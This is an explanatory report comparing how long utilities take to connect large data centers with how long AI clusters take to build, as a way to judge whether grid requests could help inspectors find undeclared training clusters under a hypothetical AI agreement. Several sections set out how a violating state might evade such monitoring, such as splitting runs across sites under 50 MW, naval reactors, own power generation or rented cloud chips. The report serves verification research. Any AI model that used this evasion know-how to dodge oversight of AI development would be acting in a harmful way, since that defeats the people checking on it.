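# Lead time of large grid connection requests compared with AI cluster build times

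## Why would anyone read grid requests to find new AI clusters?

An AI cluster is a group of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100) on a network fast enough for them to train one model together. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model in steps. Each chip computes part of every step, and the chips exchange results before the next step begins. This exchange needs a lot of bandwidth, so developers have mostly kept a large training run inside one data center or a handful of them.

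A cluster of many thousands of chips running day and night uses as much electricity as a town, which is more than the existing local wires can carry. So the developer files a connection request with the local utility or the operator of the regional transmission grid, stating how much power it needs, where, and by when. Developers often file these requests years before the power arrives, while installing the chips and starting a training run can take weeks or months. An outsider who could read the request early would therefore know about the cluster well before it could train anything.

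An inspectorate under an international agreement limiting AI training might read grid requests to find undeclared clusters. No such agreement exists yet, but several research groups have worked out how parties to one could check on each other, and most of them list electricity data among the ways to find these clusters. A grid-records monitor is anyone who reads connection requests and grid planning documents for this purpose.

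### From chips to megawatts

An H100 working at full load draws 700 watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, so 100,000 of these chips draw 70 MW by themselves. They also need servers around them, with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Their source is Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX H100, a server that holds eight of the chips and that Nvidia rates at up to 10.2 kilowatts:

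- 10,200 watts ÷ 8 chips = 1,275 watts per chip
- 1,275 watts × 100,000 chips = 127.5 MW, or about 130 MW

A server's data sheet doesn't include the power used by the rest of the site. Nearly all the electricity servers use becomes heat, and the chillers, pumps and fans that remove it need power too. The site's transformers and backup batteries also lose a little. Engineers express this overhead as the ratio of the whole site's power draw to that of its computing equipment. The ratio varies by site, and the last column of the table assumes 1.2 as an illustration.

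| H100s | Chips alone | Servers | Whole site, at an assumed ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.5 MW | 6.4 MW | 7.7 MW |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 12.8 MW | 15.3 MW |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 127.5 MW | 153 MW |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rounder figure of about 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, whichever chip supplies it. Newer chips need less power per H100-equivalent because they do more work per watt. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. At that pace, computing that takes 130 MW with H100s takes about 81 MW with chips one year newer, 51 MW with chips two years newer and 32 MW with chips three years newer.

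A monitor has to work backwards from the megawatts in a request to the number of chips. On the table's assumptions, a 100 MW site can power about 65,000 H100s. With chips three years further along the trend, the same site would have the computing power of about 270,000 H100s. The request therefore gives a rough upper limit on the cluster's computing power, and that limit rises with each chip generation.

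### What the utility has to build

Neighborhood power lines cannot feed a 130 MW site because they would have to carry too much current. For a given amount of power, the current falls as the voltage rises, and the power a wire loses as heat grows with the square of the current. At 13.8 kilovolts, a common voltage for local lines in the US, 130 MW requires roughly 5,400 amperes in each of the three conductors. At 138 kilovolts, a transmission voltage, it requires about 540 amperes, and the same wire would lose a hundredth as much power as heat.

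The power therefore has to come from the transmission grid, which the utility usually has to extend to the site by running a new high-voltage line from the nearest suitable point. It also builds a substation there, with switches, circuit breakers, and large transformers that lower the voltage to a level the data center can use. If lines or power plants further away lack the spare capacity, they need upgrades too. Engineers check for this with a grid study, which simulates the system with the new customer attached.

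A large load is a customer big enough to need its own study. Texas sets the threshold at 75 MW, and the US federal regulator used 50 MW in its orders of June 2026. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is well over both thresholds, but one of 10,000 is far below them, so the smaller cluster may produce much less paperwork.

When the equipment is ready, the utility energizes the connection (delivers power through it for the first time). The first delivery is often far below the amount requested, and the site's draw then grows along an agreed ramp schedule.

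### What the verification proposals claim for grid data

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found power monitoring in five of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes the most confident case for it. The draft agreement would have the US and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues point out that a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city and needs large transmission lines. Publicly available satellite images already show such lines at aluminum smelters and desalination plants.

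Burying the power lines could help hide a cluster, but they think it unlikely that any large data center runs on buried lines today. Digging takes a long time and satellites can see it. A cluster could also be hidden inside a plant that already has a reason to use a lot of power, so they propose inspecting such plants, including every aluminum smelter if necessary. They also expect states to share electricity data more readily than most other intelligence, because it reveals less.

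Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful for one country checking on another when clusters have at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, but only somewhat useful for a government searching its own territory for clusters of that size. They do not rate it as useful for either purpose at 1,000 H100-equivalents or below.

Scher and Thiergart include power-grid analysis in their catalog of methods but advise against relying on it. If a state split a 100,000-chip training run across 20 sites of 5,000 chips, each site would need about 6 MW, as much as about 5,500 US homes. They judge that too little to reveal a secret data center. The state might not have to build new sites, since they cite an estimate that around 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 MW. It could also use naval reactors, of which the US has at least 100, with outputs from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds.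 They would rather track chips from the factory, where a few companies control the supply, and monitor data center construction as a second check.

The value of reading large-load requests depends heavily on whether developers can train a frontier model across scattered sites at a tolerable cost. Scher and Thiergart expected that they could, and thought a state determined to cheat would willingly pay 30% extra. Their evidence in 2024 was mixed. The demonstrations with slow links between sites were small, while Google had trained its Gemini models across several data centers over its own fast network. If they are right, a violator doesn't need a single very large connection, which removes most of the reason to read these requests.

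Koopmanschap and Barten worry more about mistaking other facilities for AI clusters. A utility can see a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents drawing 10 MW around the clock, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines draw power in much the same way. US government statisticians have counted 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an estimated total of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, so a large load isn't proof of AI chips. Monitoring also needs the utility's cooperation, which a hostile state can withhold, and a developer can avoid the grid altogether by generating its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten still see a use for monitoring alongside satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may have very unusual electricity use.

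The fourth proposal, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), sets out six independent layers of verification, none of which includes grid records. It does call for power measurements, but from sensors inside data centers that inspectors already know about. It favors tracking chips over tracking electricity, because electricity has so many other uses and an operator can spread its computing over many sites, though it acknowledges that large AI data centers often have a dedicated substation or a power plant next door. It classes satellite images, open-source information and suppliers' documents as supplements that a determined state could get around, and grid records would presumably belong in the same class.

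### Why the request matters more than the meter

Most of this discussion concerns existing electricity use or power lines, and hardly mentions the grid requests that come before them. But consumption data begin only when the cluster starts running, which may be too late. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly a cluster could reach their limit of 10^24 operations, assuming each H100 performs 10^15 operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours, and a cluster of 10,000 would take a little over a day. An inspector working from last month's meter readings would learn about either run only after it had finished.

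The urgency depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban only runs above 10^27 operations. The same 100,000 chips would need about 116 days to reach that limit, long enough for a meter to be of some use.

Paperwork has helped find data centers before. Epoch AI, a research organization, built a catalog of large AI data centers from permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten say it covers sites with about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That share is modest, but Epoch looked only for large, visible facilities and had no inspector's powers.

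Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, the search for hidden sites would only have to cover those that existed when the agreement began. Requests for new connections would then add little. They are most useful where chip tracking does not exist or misses some chips, as is the case now. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in the count for China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of this remainder could also be traced, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

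### Warning time

The usefulness of a grid request depends on its warning time, which is the time from when a monitor can first read a record of the site to when the cluster can start training.

The start date itself depends on two jobs. The utility has to deliver enough power, and the builder has to put up the building, install the chips and get them working together. The two jobs overlap, since nobody has to wait for the substation before pouring concrete. Training can start when the later of the two is done:

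warning time = (later of power date and cluster date) − date the record becomes readable

The warning time runs from the day a grid request's record becomes readable until both the cluster and its power are ready. In an invented example, the record becomes readable on March 1, 2027, the builder has the cluster ready on September 1, 2028, and the utility delivers the power on March 1, 2029. The warning time is 24 months, and the chips sit idle for the last six. If the utility instead delivers the power on January 1, 2028, after 10 months, the warning time is 18 months because the cluster is ready last. Adding the lengths of the two jobs gives the wrong answer in both cases.

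Speeding up one job therefore shortens the warning only if that job would have finished last. If the builder finished the job three months sooner, the monitor would have just as much warning in the first case but three months less in the second.

The warning time depends as much on when a request becomes public as on when the cluster starts. A developer may file a request long before anyone outside the utility can see it, and each month of secrecy shortens the warning by a month. If the first public record appears after the cluster has started, the warning time is negative.

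The power date also depends on how large a cluster the monitor cares about. If a site asks for 150 MW and receives 30 MW at first energization, that 30 MW can run nearly 20,000 H100s on the assumptions of the table above. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would pass 10^24 operations in about 14 hours. A monitor who measured warning time to the date of full power, perhaps years later, would badly overstate it.

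## How long does a utility take to connect a large data center?

In northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, a data center that needs a new high-voltage line typically waits about four years for power. A smaller one that can use existing lines often waits one or two years. In 2024 the local utility warned that its largest new customers might wait up to seven years.

Each US utility has its own procedure for handling large connection requests. In *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection*, a US government laboratory report, Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note that there is no standard way to manage them. Dominion Energy, the utility in northern Virginia, and ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, have described their steps in enough detail to follow a request from start to finish.

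### The stages of a request in Virginia

Data centers in Dominion's territory drew 4 GW at the 2025 peak. Blackwell (2026), the director of Dominion's data center practice, explained the company's contracts in a January letter to PJM, the region's grid operator. A customer goes through five stages: an assessment, the first contract, the second contract, most of the construction, and the third contract.

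For the assessment, the developer sends Dominion Energy a site plan, a ramp schedule and a load letter stating how much power it wants. Dominion's engineers look at the nearby lines and substations and draft a preliminary plan for supplying the site. According to Dominion's customer guidance page, *Data Center Requests*, sites close to transmission lines and substations can get power sooner, and sites in dense urban areas usually take longer.

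The size of the request matters even more. Dominion can often serve a site below 50 MW from its existing local lines, which typically takes one to two years. A site above 50 MW will most likely need a longer transmission line and a new substation. On the same assumptions as before, 50 MW can run about 33,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 operations in about eight and a half hours. Clusters that a monitor would care about can therefore be small enough to get the faster connection.

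Once the developer controls the land and has an engineered site plan, it can join Dominion's engineering queue by signing an engineering letter of authorization and paying a $250,000 deposit. The engineering study typically takes 9 to 12 months and lists the required infrastructure, an estimated energization date and a projected cost. The developer can still withdraw at this point.

The deposit is tiny compared with the cost of the project. *2026 Global Data Center Outlook*, by the large property consultancy JLL, forecasts an average construction cost of $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, excluding computers. At that rate, a 100 MW building would cost about $1.1 billion, roughly 4,500 times the deposit. Developers can afford to ask about several sites at once, and Powell and colleagues report that they do, to find out where they can build soonest. Some analysts they cite think utilities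 receive as many as ten requests for every data center that developers will eventually build, and engineers have to spend time on the unbuilt ones too.

After the study, the customer has 90 days to request a construction letter of authorization and another 90 days to sign it. If it misses the second deadline, Dominion cancels the project. By signing, the customer reserves capacity and becomes liable for Dominion's spending if it later pulls out. The customer must also pay deposits on equipment with long delivery times and promise to sign a service agreement before energization.

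**Building.** Dominion orders that equipment once it has the deposits, and refunds them when it energizes the connection, typically three years after the order. In the meantime it designs the lines and substation, acquires the land rights and permits, files with regulators where the law requires it, and builds. Many of these steps overlap.

The **service agreement** is the contract for the electricity itself, and it sets the capacity, the collateral and the rate. Dominion will not install a meter without it. A customer who refuses to sign loses the project and has to reimburse everything Dominion has spent on it.

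Blackwell gives no total, but his figures add up to one:

- engineering study: 9 to 12 months
- requesting and signing the construction agreement: up to 6 months
- equipment order to energization: typically 36 months
- total: 45 to 54 months, or 3¾ to 4½ years

The total excludes the assessment, the time the developer needs to secure the land, and any gap between signing and ordering. It also describes a typical schedule and does not show how widely projects vary or how much longer the biggest ones take.

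A data center can start drawing power before its permanent connection is ready. Dominion describes a "bridging solution" that supplies enough electricity for testing and early operation while it finishes the permanent connection. A monitor who counted 45 to 54 months from the engineering agreement could therefore miss a smaller cluster that started on bridging power. Power use keeps growing after the site is connected. Bisnow's *Dominion Energy Will Connect 15 New Data Centers In Virginia This Year* quotes a Dominion executive who said customers used to take four or five years to reach full capacity and now take closer to two or three.

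Most of the capacity Dominion has under contract is still at an early stage. In July 2025 it had service agreements for 9.8 GW, construction agreements for 7.1 GW and engineering agreements for 30.1 GW. Customers with engineering agreements, which made up nearly two-thirds of the total, had paid for a study but made no further commitment.

### Why the building stage takes three years

Connection time depends partly on how long it takes to get equipment for the new substation, mainly large transformers and switchgear (circuit breakers and switches). Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, puts the delivery time at two to four years from most manufacturers. Her trade magazine article names no source for the figure, but Idaho National Laboratory's *Bridging the Gap for Powering Data Centers* (2026) lists large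 transformers among the purchases that take too long to keep up with data center construction. Dominion blames industry-wide supply-chain delays for its current timelines.

If Lovely's range is right, delivery of a transformer at the slow end would alone take longer than the three years Dominion typically needs to connect a large data center. Dominion's usual orders presumably arrive sooner.

JLL estimates that equipment for data center projects takes 33 weeks to arrive on average worldwide, 50% longer than before 2020, according to the trade publication Facilities Management Advisor. That average covers data center equipment in general. The transformers in Lovely's estimate take three to six times as long, so the average is a poor guide to how soon a utility can finish a substation.

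The other slow part is getting permission to build the line. A new transmission line crosses other people's land, so the utility has to choose a route, negotiate with landowners and often get a regulator's approval. In Texas, a new line usually goes through ERCOT's regional planning and then may need a certificate from the state's Public Utility Commission. *Powering Texas at the Speed of Business* (Korgel, Mishra and Wu, 2026), which defines the speed of business as six months, reports that planning and approval together can take longer than designing and building the line.

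The report summarizes a March 2026 symposium at which developers, utilities and officials spoke anonymously. Two consulting firms that work on Texas energy policy sponsored it. Developers have an interest in blaming the planning process, but utilities and ERCOT also attended, and the steps in the complaint do exist.

The utility orders equipment while it is still seeking approvals, so faster transformer delivery would not help a site whose power line still has no approved route.

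### The process in Texas

Dominion studies a new customer's request and builds the connection itself. In Texas, the local transmission company takes the request, studies it and builds the lines, while ERCOT reviews the studies and decides when the customer may draw power. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) sets out the rules that took effect on December 15, 2025, for sites of 75 MW or more.

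The developer tells the transmission company how much power it wants and when, and supplies a ramp schedule. ERCOT gives the project an identification number and agrees with the transmission company on what to study. The transmission company then studies whether any line would overload in normal operation or after a failure, whether the grid would stay stable after a sudden disturbance, and how much current would flow in a short circuit.

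ERCOT has ten business days to comment on the draft results and can extend that by twenty. It then has ten more to decide on the final version. Its own reviews should take at most 40 business days, or eight weeks, not counting time the transmission company spends revising its work. ERCOT says reviews have taken anywhere from a few days to many weeks, partly because it had to wait for answers.

After approval, the developer has 180 days to sign the agreements, provide financial security and tell the transmission company to start construction. If the developer misses this deadline, ERCOT can cancel the project. Dominion's two 90-day windows add up to the same length.

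The up-front cost may differ much more. Korgel and colleagues discuss a rule, proposed by the Public Utility Commission, that would require $50,000 per megawatt in security at an early stage, only 20% of it refundable. A 100 MW site would have to put up $5 million, twenty times Dominion's engineering deposit. Participants disliked paying that much before knowing when they would get power, though a larger payment would also discourage requests for projects that nobody intends to build.

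ERCOT does not give a typical time for the whole process, but it does explain why projects energize late. The first reason it gives is that studies have to be repeated. In a hypothetical example, two developers ask for power near a line that has room for 500 MW more. The first wants 300 MW and the second wants 400 MW. If the second completes its study and signs its agreements while engineers are still studying the first request, they have to redo the first study with the extra 400 MW on the line. Only 100 MW of room remains, so the first developer has to wait for an upgrade. ERCOT says re-studies are often unavoidable because so many developers are requesting power, and many of them want a gigawatt or more.

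A developer can also trigger a new study by changing its own plans, for example by moving the connection point or asking to receive power much earlier. The connection date may remain uncertain even after a study is approved. If the study shows that the grid needs upgrades to carry the full load, ERCOT ties the later steps of the schedule to the completion of those upgrades. Participants at the Texas symposium were unsure whether an approved project would have transmission in time.

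ERCOT's remaining reasons concern problems that appeared after many projects had started. Data centers switch to their batteries when the grid voltage dips briefly, so a large group of them can stop drawing grid power within seconds. Power plants are then producing far more than customers are using. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a line fault in northern Virginia in July 2026 after which data centers cut their draw by about 3.9 GW. ERCOT now tests in simulation whether each new site would stay connected through a dip. If a site fails the test and its disconnection would endanger the grid, it has to wait until ERCOT has the tools to cut its draw when necessary. ERCOT also warned that new state rules could delay projects already under way.

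From 2022 to November 2025, 5.3 GW of large loads were energized in ERCOT, about 2% of the total load in its connection process. ERCOT had not yet received a completed study for most of the rest.

### Connection times by region

Most published figures for connection times concern Virginia. Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* (2024) reported that in August 2024 Dominion's transmission arm told the utilities it serves that large data centers would wait one to three years longer than before. The usual wait had been three to four years, according to Axios (2024), so the new range was four to seven. The longer wait applied only to sites above 100 MW that Dominion had not already evaluated. A Dominion executive said the delay had already existed for some time.

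That letter is now more than two years old. The typical schedule Blackwell gave in January 2026, 3¾ to 4½ years, overlaps only the bottom of the letter's range, perhaps because he describes data centers of all sizes. By May 2026, Dominion had assigned connection dates through 2031 to 25 GW of projects, so the last of these could wait up to five and a half more years. Another 45 GW had no dates yet, so any estimate of their wait would be a guess.

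Elsewhere in the US the evidence is thinner. Area Development, a magazine about business locations, says waits of two to four years are now common in core US markets, in a discussion of the 2026 outlook from CBRE, another property company. *Large Load Reform*, by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, reports that developers in some regions wait as long as seven years. The paper reviews the federal regulator's June 2026 orders requiring six grid operators to justify or improve their rules for large customers.

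| Place and size | Connection time | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia, under 50 MW | 1–2 years, often on existing lines | Dominion Energy, undated |
| Northern Virginia, large customers | 3–4 years, the usual time before the 2024 warning | Axios, September 2024 |
| Northern Virginia, over 100 MW | up to 7 years | Bloomberg Law, August 2024 |
| Northern Virginia, typical data center | 3¾–4½ years from the engineering agreement | calculated from Blackwell, January 2026 |
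| Texas, 75 MW or more | no overall time; up to 8 weeks of ERCOT review and 180 days to sign | ERCOT, December 2025 |
| Core US markets | 2–4 years | Area Development, on the 2026 outlook |
| "Primary" data center markets | more than 4 years on average | JLL, 2026 |
| Slowest US regions | up to 7 years | Majkut and colleagues, July 2026 |

These figures don't all cover the same period. Lovely counts from the first request until the utility can deliver the contracted megawatts. The Virginia total runs from the engineering agreement, which comes later, until energization, when the customer may still be drawing only part of its capacity. Two equally fast utilities could therefore report times a year or more apart.

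### Is four years the US average?

Newspapers and trade magazines often say that an American data center waits four years on average for a grid connection, a figure that comes from JLL. Bruns reported in *Site Selection* magazine that JLL said in August that the US average had reached four years. JLL's 2026 outlook says only that the average wait in "primary data center markets" is more than four years. It doesn't list those markets there or explain how it calculated the average. Lovely nevertheless cites the outlook for a national average.

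Dominion's own documents suggest that the figure is about right for a large new connection in the most crowded US market. They also show that it is a poor national average, because Dominion connects many sites under 50 MW in half that time or less, and a site in a quieter area, next to a substation with spare capacity, may not need a new line at all.

The government laboratory reports do not establish how long a connection takes. Powell and colleagues cite a developer who told a reporter that a few years ago his company could get power almost anywhere in the country within a year, but that the required upgrades and connections may now take five to seven years or more. He is experienced, but he was speaking only about his own projects. His account and Lovely's claim that waits were 12 to 18 months in 2022 both support the view that waits have grown sharply, but neither is a measurement. Idaho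 National Laboratory describes utility upgrades, permits and equipment purchases as multi-year cycles, which could mean anything from two years up.

For a monitor, the shortest wait available for a given number of megawatts matters more than the average. Powell and colleagues point out that a data center can go almost anywhere with electricity and a good internet connection, and that developers already apply in several places to find the fastest grid connection. A developer who wanted to start a cluster before anybody noticed would have even more reason to do so. On Dominion's figures, the shortest wait is one to two years for a site just under 50 MW.

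Grid operators in the EU also increasingly report speculative or immature requests and exceptionally long queues, according to Mughees and colleagues. JLL lists Ireland among the places that now require data centers to bring their own power, so a developer there has to arrange a power supply as well as a grid connection. Without local evidence, the US times above are not reliable estimates for Ireland or the rest of the EU.

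### Power plants wait in a different queue

A second set of figures seems to confirm the four-year wait. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tracks how long projects spend in the queues of US grid operators. The 2025 edition of its report *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues) found that the typical project completed in 2024 had taken 55 months, or about 4.6 years, from its request to the start of operation, up from 36 months in 2015 and 22 months in 2008. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, the company that collects the laboratory's data, gives a median of 4.8 years for projects completed in the first half of 2026.

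All of these projects are power plants and batteries that would sell electricity to the grid, not data centers that would buy it. The similarity to JLL's four years is a coincidence, or at most a sign that both kinds of project face the same shortage of lines and transformers.

Engineers studying a power plant's connection mainly check whether the grid can carry its output to customers. For a data center, Powell and colleagues explain, they focus on supplying one site reliably and on how quickly its demand will rise. The federal regulator has a standard procedure for connecting power plants, while data centers follow the local utility's procedure.

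The 55 months are measured until a plant begins commercial operation, so they also include time unrelated to the utility, when the owner is raising money and building the plant. If a solar developer signs a connection agreement after two years and then takes another two to find a lender, all four years are counted.

The median covers only completed plants, so a project still unfinished after waiting eight years could not raise it. Rand and colleagues found that 19% of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2019 were operating by the end of 2024. They had start dates for 72% of the completed projects.

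Lovely's article confuses the queue for generation and storage with the queue for data centers. To explain why data centers wait, she cites the laboratory's count of more than 2,060 GW seeking grid connection at the end of 2025. Mughees and colleagues state that this total consists of 1,312 GW of generation and 749 GW of storage and excludes data center requests. Lovely also calls it more than twice the country's installed generating capacity, but it is roughly 1.6 times the capacity of about 1,320 GW that Rand and colleagues give for a year earlier. She gives seven years as the average wait for a 100 MW connection in northern Virginia, whereas Dominion had named seven years as the longest wait for sites above that size.

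Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory covers customers separately in *Speed to Power* (2026), which deals with connecting large loads and is the better source of evidence on data centers.

The power plant queue can still delay a data center indirectly. A new customer needs generation as well as wires, and where a region has little spare generation, the utility may finish the substation before it has enough power to supply the site in full. The utility can then make the customer wait for new plants, or connect the site early if the customer agrees to use less power when supply is short.

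## How long does it take to build a cluster and start training?

Since 2024, the fastest builders have needed about 16 months to build a large AI data center on bare ground and get its first chips running. Builders who started with an existing building needed four to eight months. At the best-documented site, installing tens of thousands of accelerators in a nearly finished hall took about three months.

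Dominion typically takes 45 months or more to complete a large grid connection. A developer could wait two years to start building and still have the cluster ready before the power is connected.

### The stages of a build

A developer has to buy the accelerators, build or convert a hall, fit it with power and cooling, install the racks (cabinets full of servers), connect them into a network and test the cluster.

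The wait for chips depends on how many the developer wants, and Epoch AI estimated these waits in a newsletter article on the growth of AI computing. A developer can rent hundreds or a few thousand accelerators from a cloud company almost at once, and Google Cloud asks for between six hours' and three days' notice. Epoch calculates that 1,000 H100s running for two months at 30% of full speed perform around 10^24 operations, which is the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A developer could therefore reach that limit in two months on rented chips, without construction or a grid request.

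Developers who want tens of thousands of chips usually buy them, and Epoch estimates the wait at about half a year. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 A100s (Nvidia's chip before the H100) to its research supercomputer, and analysts reported waits of tens of weeks for H100s. These are older chips, so the wait in 2026 may differ. Ordering chips doesn't have to delay training, because the developer can place the order during construction.

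Constructing the building takes the longest. Stargate Abilene is a Texas campus that the company Crusoe is building for OpenAI, and Oracle owns the chips. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, builders began clearing land on May 31, 2024, and Oracle delivered the first racks about a year later, in June 2025. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, builders at another Texas campus for OpenAI cleared land in August 2025, started the steel frame by January 2026 and were roofing the first building in April.

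Crews can install power and cooling while others finish the building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that xAI (which Epoch now lists as SpaceXAI) began a Memphis data center in February 2025 and had 121 chillers outside it six months later, enough for about 200 MW. Some power equipment may be older than the project. Abilene had a substation from 2022, which its owner expanded in 2024. Epoch judges it big enough for the first two buildings. The campus's larger 1 GW substation was still unfinished when Building 1 started up.

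Racks need power and cooling to run, but installers can bring them in before the building is finished. Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene's Building 1 when the interior was not due to be finished until September. Epoch thinks the building was fully running by late September 2025, with 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to 127,000 H100s in computing power. Epoch bases this on its judgment that three months is enough time to install that many chips, not on an installation log. Installing them evenly over 100 days would mean adding about 1,300 H100-equivalents a day, or 10,000 in eight days.

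As the racks arrive, technicians connect them with network cables, test the machines and replace faulty parts. Epoch AI does not time the cabling, testing or first training run separately, so its dates for a working cluster may be somewhat earlier than the start of training. A developer can also train on part of a cluster while installers finish the rest. Epoch's *Colossus 1* lists 25,000 H100-equivalents at xAI's first Memphis site on August 11, 2024, and 100,000 three weeks later.

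| Stage | Time | Can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of accelerators | about 6 months | all of the construction |
| Clearing land and raising the first building | roughly 8 to 12 months at the two Texas sites | chip orders, work on the substation |
| Power and cooling | first 200 MW of chillers in place within 6 months at Colossus 2 | work on the building |
| Installing racks | about 3 months for 50,000 chips at Abilene | the last interior work |
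| Network and testing | no separate measurement | rack installation |
| First training run | no separate measurement | installation of the remaining racks |

On a campus of several buildings, different buildings are at different stages at the same time. In September 2025, Abilene's Building 1 was running while builders were finishing Building 2 and fitting chillers at Building 3, and they had just put the roof on Building 4.

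### How Epoch AI dates a data center

Nearly all the dates in this section come from Epoch AI's database, which covered 13 US sites when it opened in November 2025. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

For its measurements of build speed, Epoch AI looks for three dates at each site:

- **Start of construction:** the first land clearing or building work that appears in satellite images or local permits.
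- **First operation:** the first sign that the site is drawing power, from official documents or from images of a finished building with its cooling and power equipment in place.
- **1 GW:** the day the whole site's power capacity, including cooling, reaches a gigawatt.

Epoch estimates the power by measuring the chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, since their size depends on how much heat the servers give off. It then compares the result with permits and company statements.

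Satellite images don't show racks being installed inside a building, so Epoch assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. It considers this the typical time for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch doesn't count the building as operating until it has evidence of both.

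Epoch says the true cooling capacity could be twice or half its estimate, depending on how fast the fans run. In the two cases where it knew the true capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had only a rougher check, such as the number of chips, its estimates were off by a factor of 1.5 or less.

The dates are also imprecise. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, weather permitting, but high-resolution ones are rare, and Epoch has only five of Abilene. Some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power, and others when the cluster comes online.

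The 150-day assumption looks short compared with Epoch's own later records. Abilene's Building 4 had a roof by September 26, 2025, and Epoch estimates that it started running around May 23, 2026, at least 239 days later. At New Carlisle, an Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, Building 11 had a roof on May 10, 2025, and Epoch counted it as running on December 23, 227 days later, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Both start dates are estimates, and a building may have been running for weeks before Epoch counted it. Still, Epoch has begun to allow more time at some sites. At Shackelford, it adds six months to the builder's expected construction completion date.

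The assumption also affects the build times. Epoch dates the start of operations in New Carlisle's first seven buildings to June 23, 2025, because their roofs had been complete for over five months. The first confirmation came on October 17, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running there. So the buildings could have started up to four months later than Epoch's date.

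Epoch AI made a larger mistake at Abilene. On April 17, 2026, its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the campus at 0.6 GW, with four of its eight buildings running. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which matched only two buildings. Epoch then halved its estimate of the working capacity and moved the date for 0.6 GW from April 1 to late May, according to its *Changelog*. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in satellite images on March 24, so an analyst who had only those images would have estimated that OpenAI had twice as much computing power as it did.

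Better evidence exists for some sites. At a Meta campus in Ohio, an infrared drone video from August 2026 showed hot roof vents on four halls in a group of six and cool ones on the other two, so Epoch counted four as running. But getting such a video requires flying a drone near the site, which a state hiding a cluster would be unlikely to allow.

### Bare ground, existing building or first rack

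Published build times often start from different points, and a record for one kind of project is weak evidence about another. The table gives the time to the first large cluster at seven sites, using Epoch's dates. IT power is the power the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overhead.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* covers a campus that Epoch thinks provides training capacity for OpenAI. Epoch's *Meta Prometheus* covers a campus in Ohio, and its *Huawei Horinger* covers a site in Inner Mongolia, China.

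| Site | Started from | Start | First large cluster running | Time | IT power at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | former factory | Apr 2024 | Sep 2024 | 4 months | 139 MW |
| Colossus 2 | existing building | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | 8 months | 239 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | bare ground | May 2024 | Sep 2025 | 16 months | 103 MW |
| New Carlisle | bare ground | Feb 2024 | June 2025 | 16 months | 398 MW |
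| Huawei Horinger | bare ground | Oct 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months | 42 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | bare ground | July 2023 | Apr 2026 | 33 months | 369 MW |
| Meta Prometheus | bare ground | Apr 2022 | Oct 2025 | 42 months | 76 MW |

Epoch says the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. Three of the five sites built on bare ground did so, but Prometheus and Fairwater took longer. Meta cleared the land for the first Prometheus buildings in April 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so it may have planned them as ordinary data centers. Epoch doesn't explain why Fairwater took 33 months.

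A bigger first phase did not take longer to build. Amazon brought up nearly four times as much power at New Carlisle as Crusoe and Oracle did at Abilene, in the same 16 months, because it built seven buildings in parallel. Epoch's newsletter article had estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year. For a site costing $10 billion to $30 billion, its table gave two to three years, although the text allowed for one to three. New Carlisle's first phase took 16 months and cost about $15 billion by Epoch's estimate. The comparison slightly favors New Carlisle, since the article also counted planning before construction.

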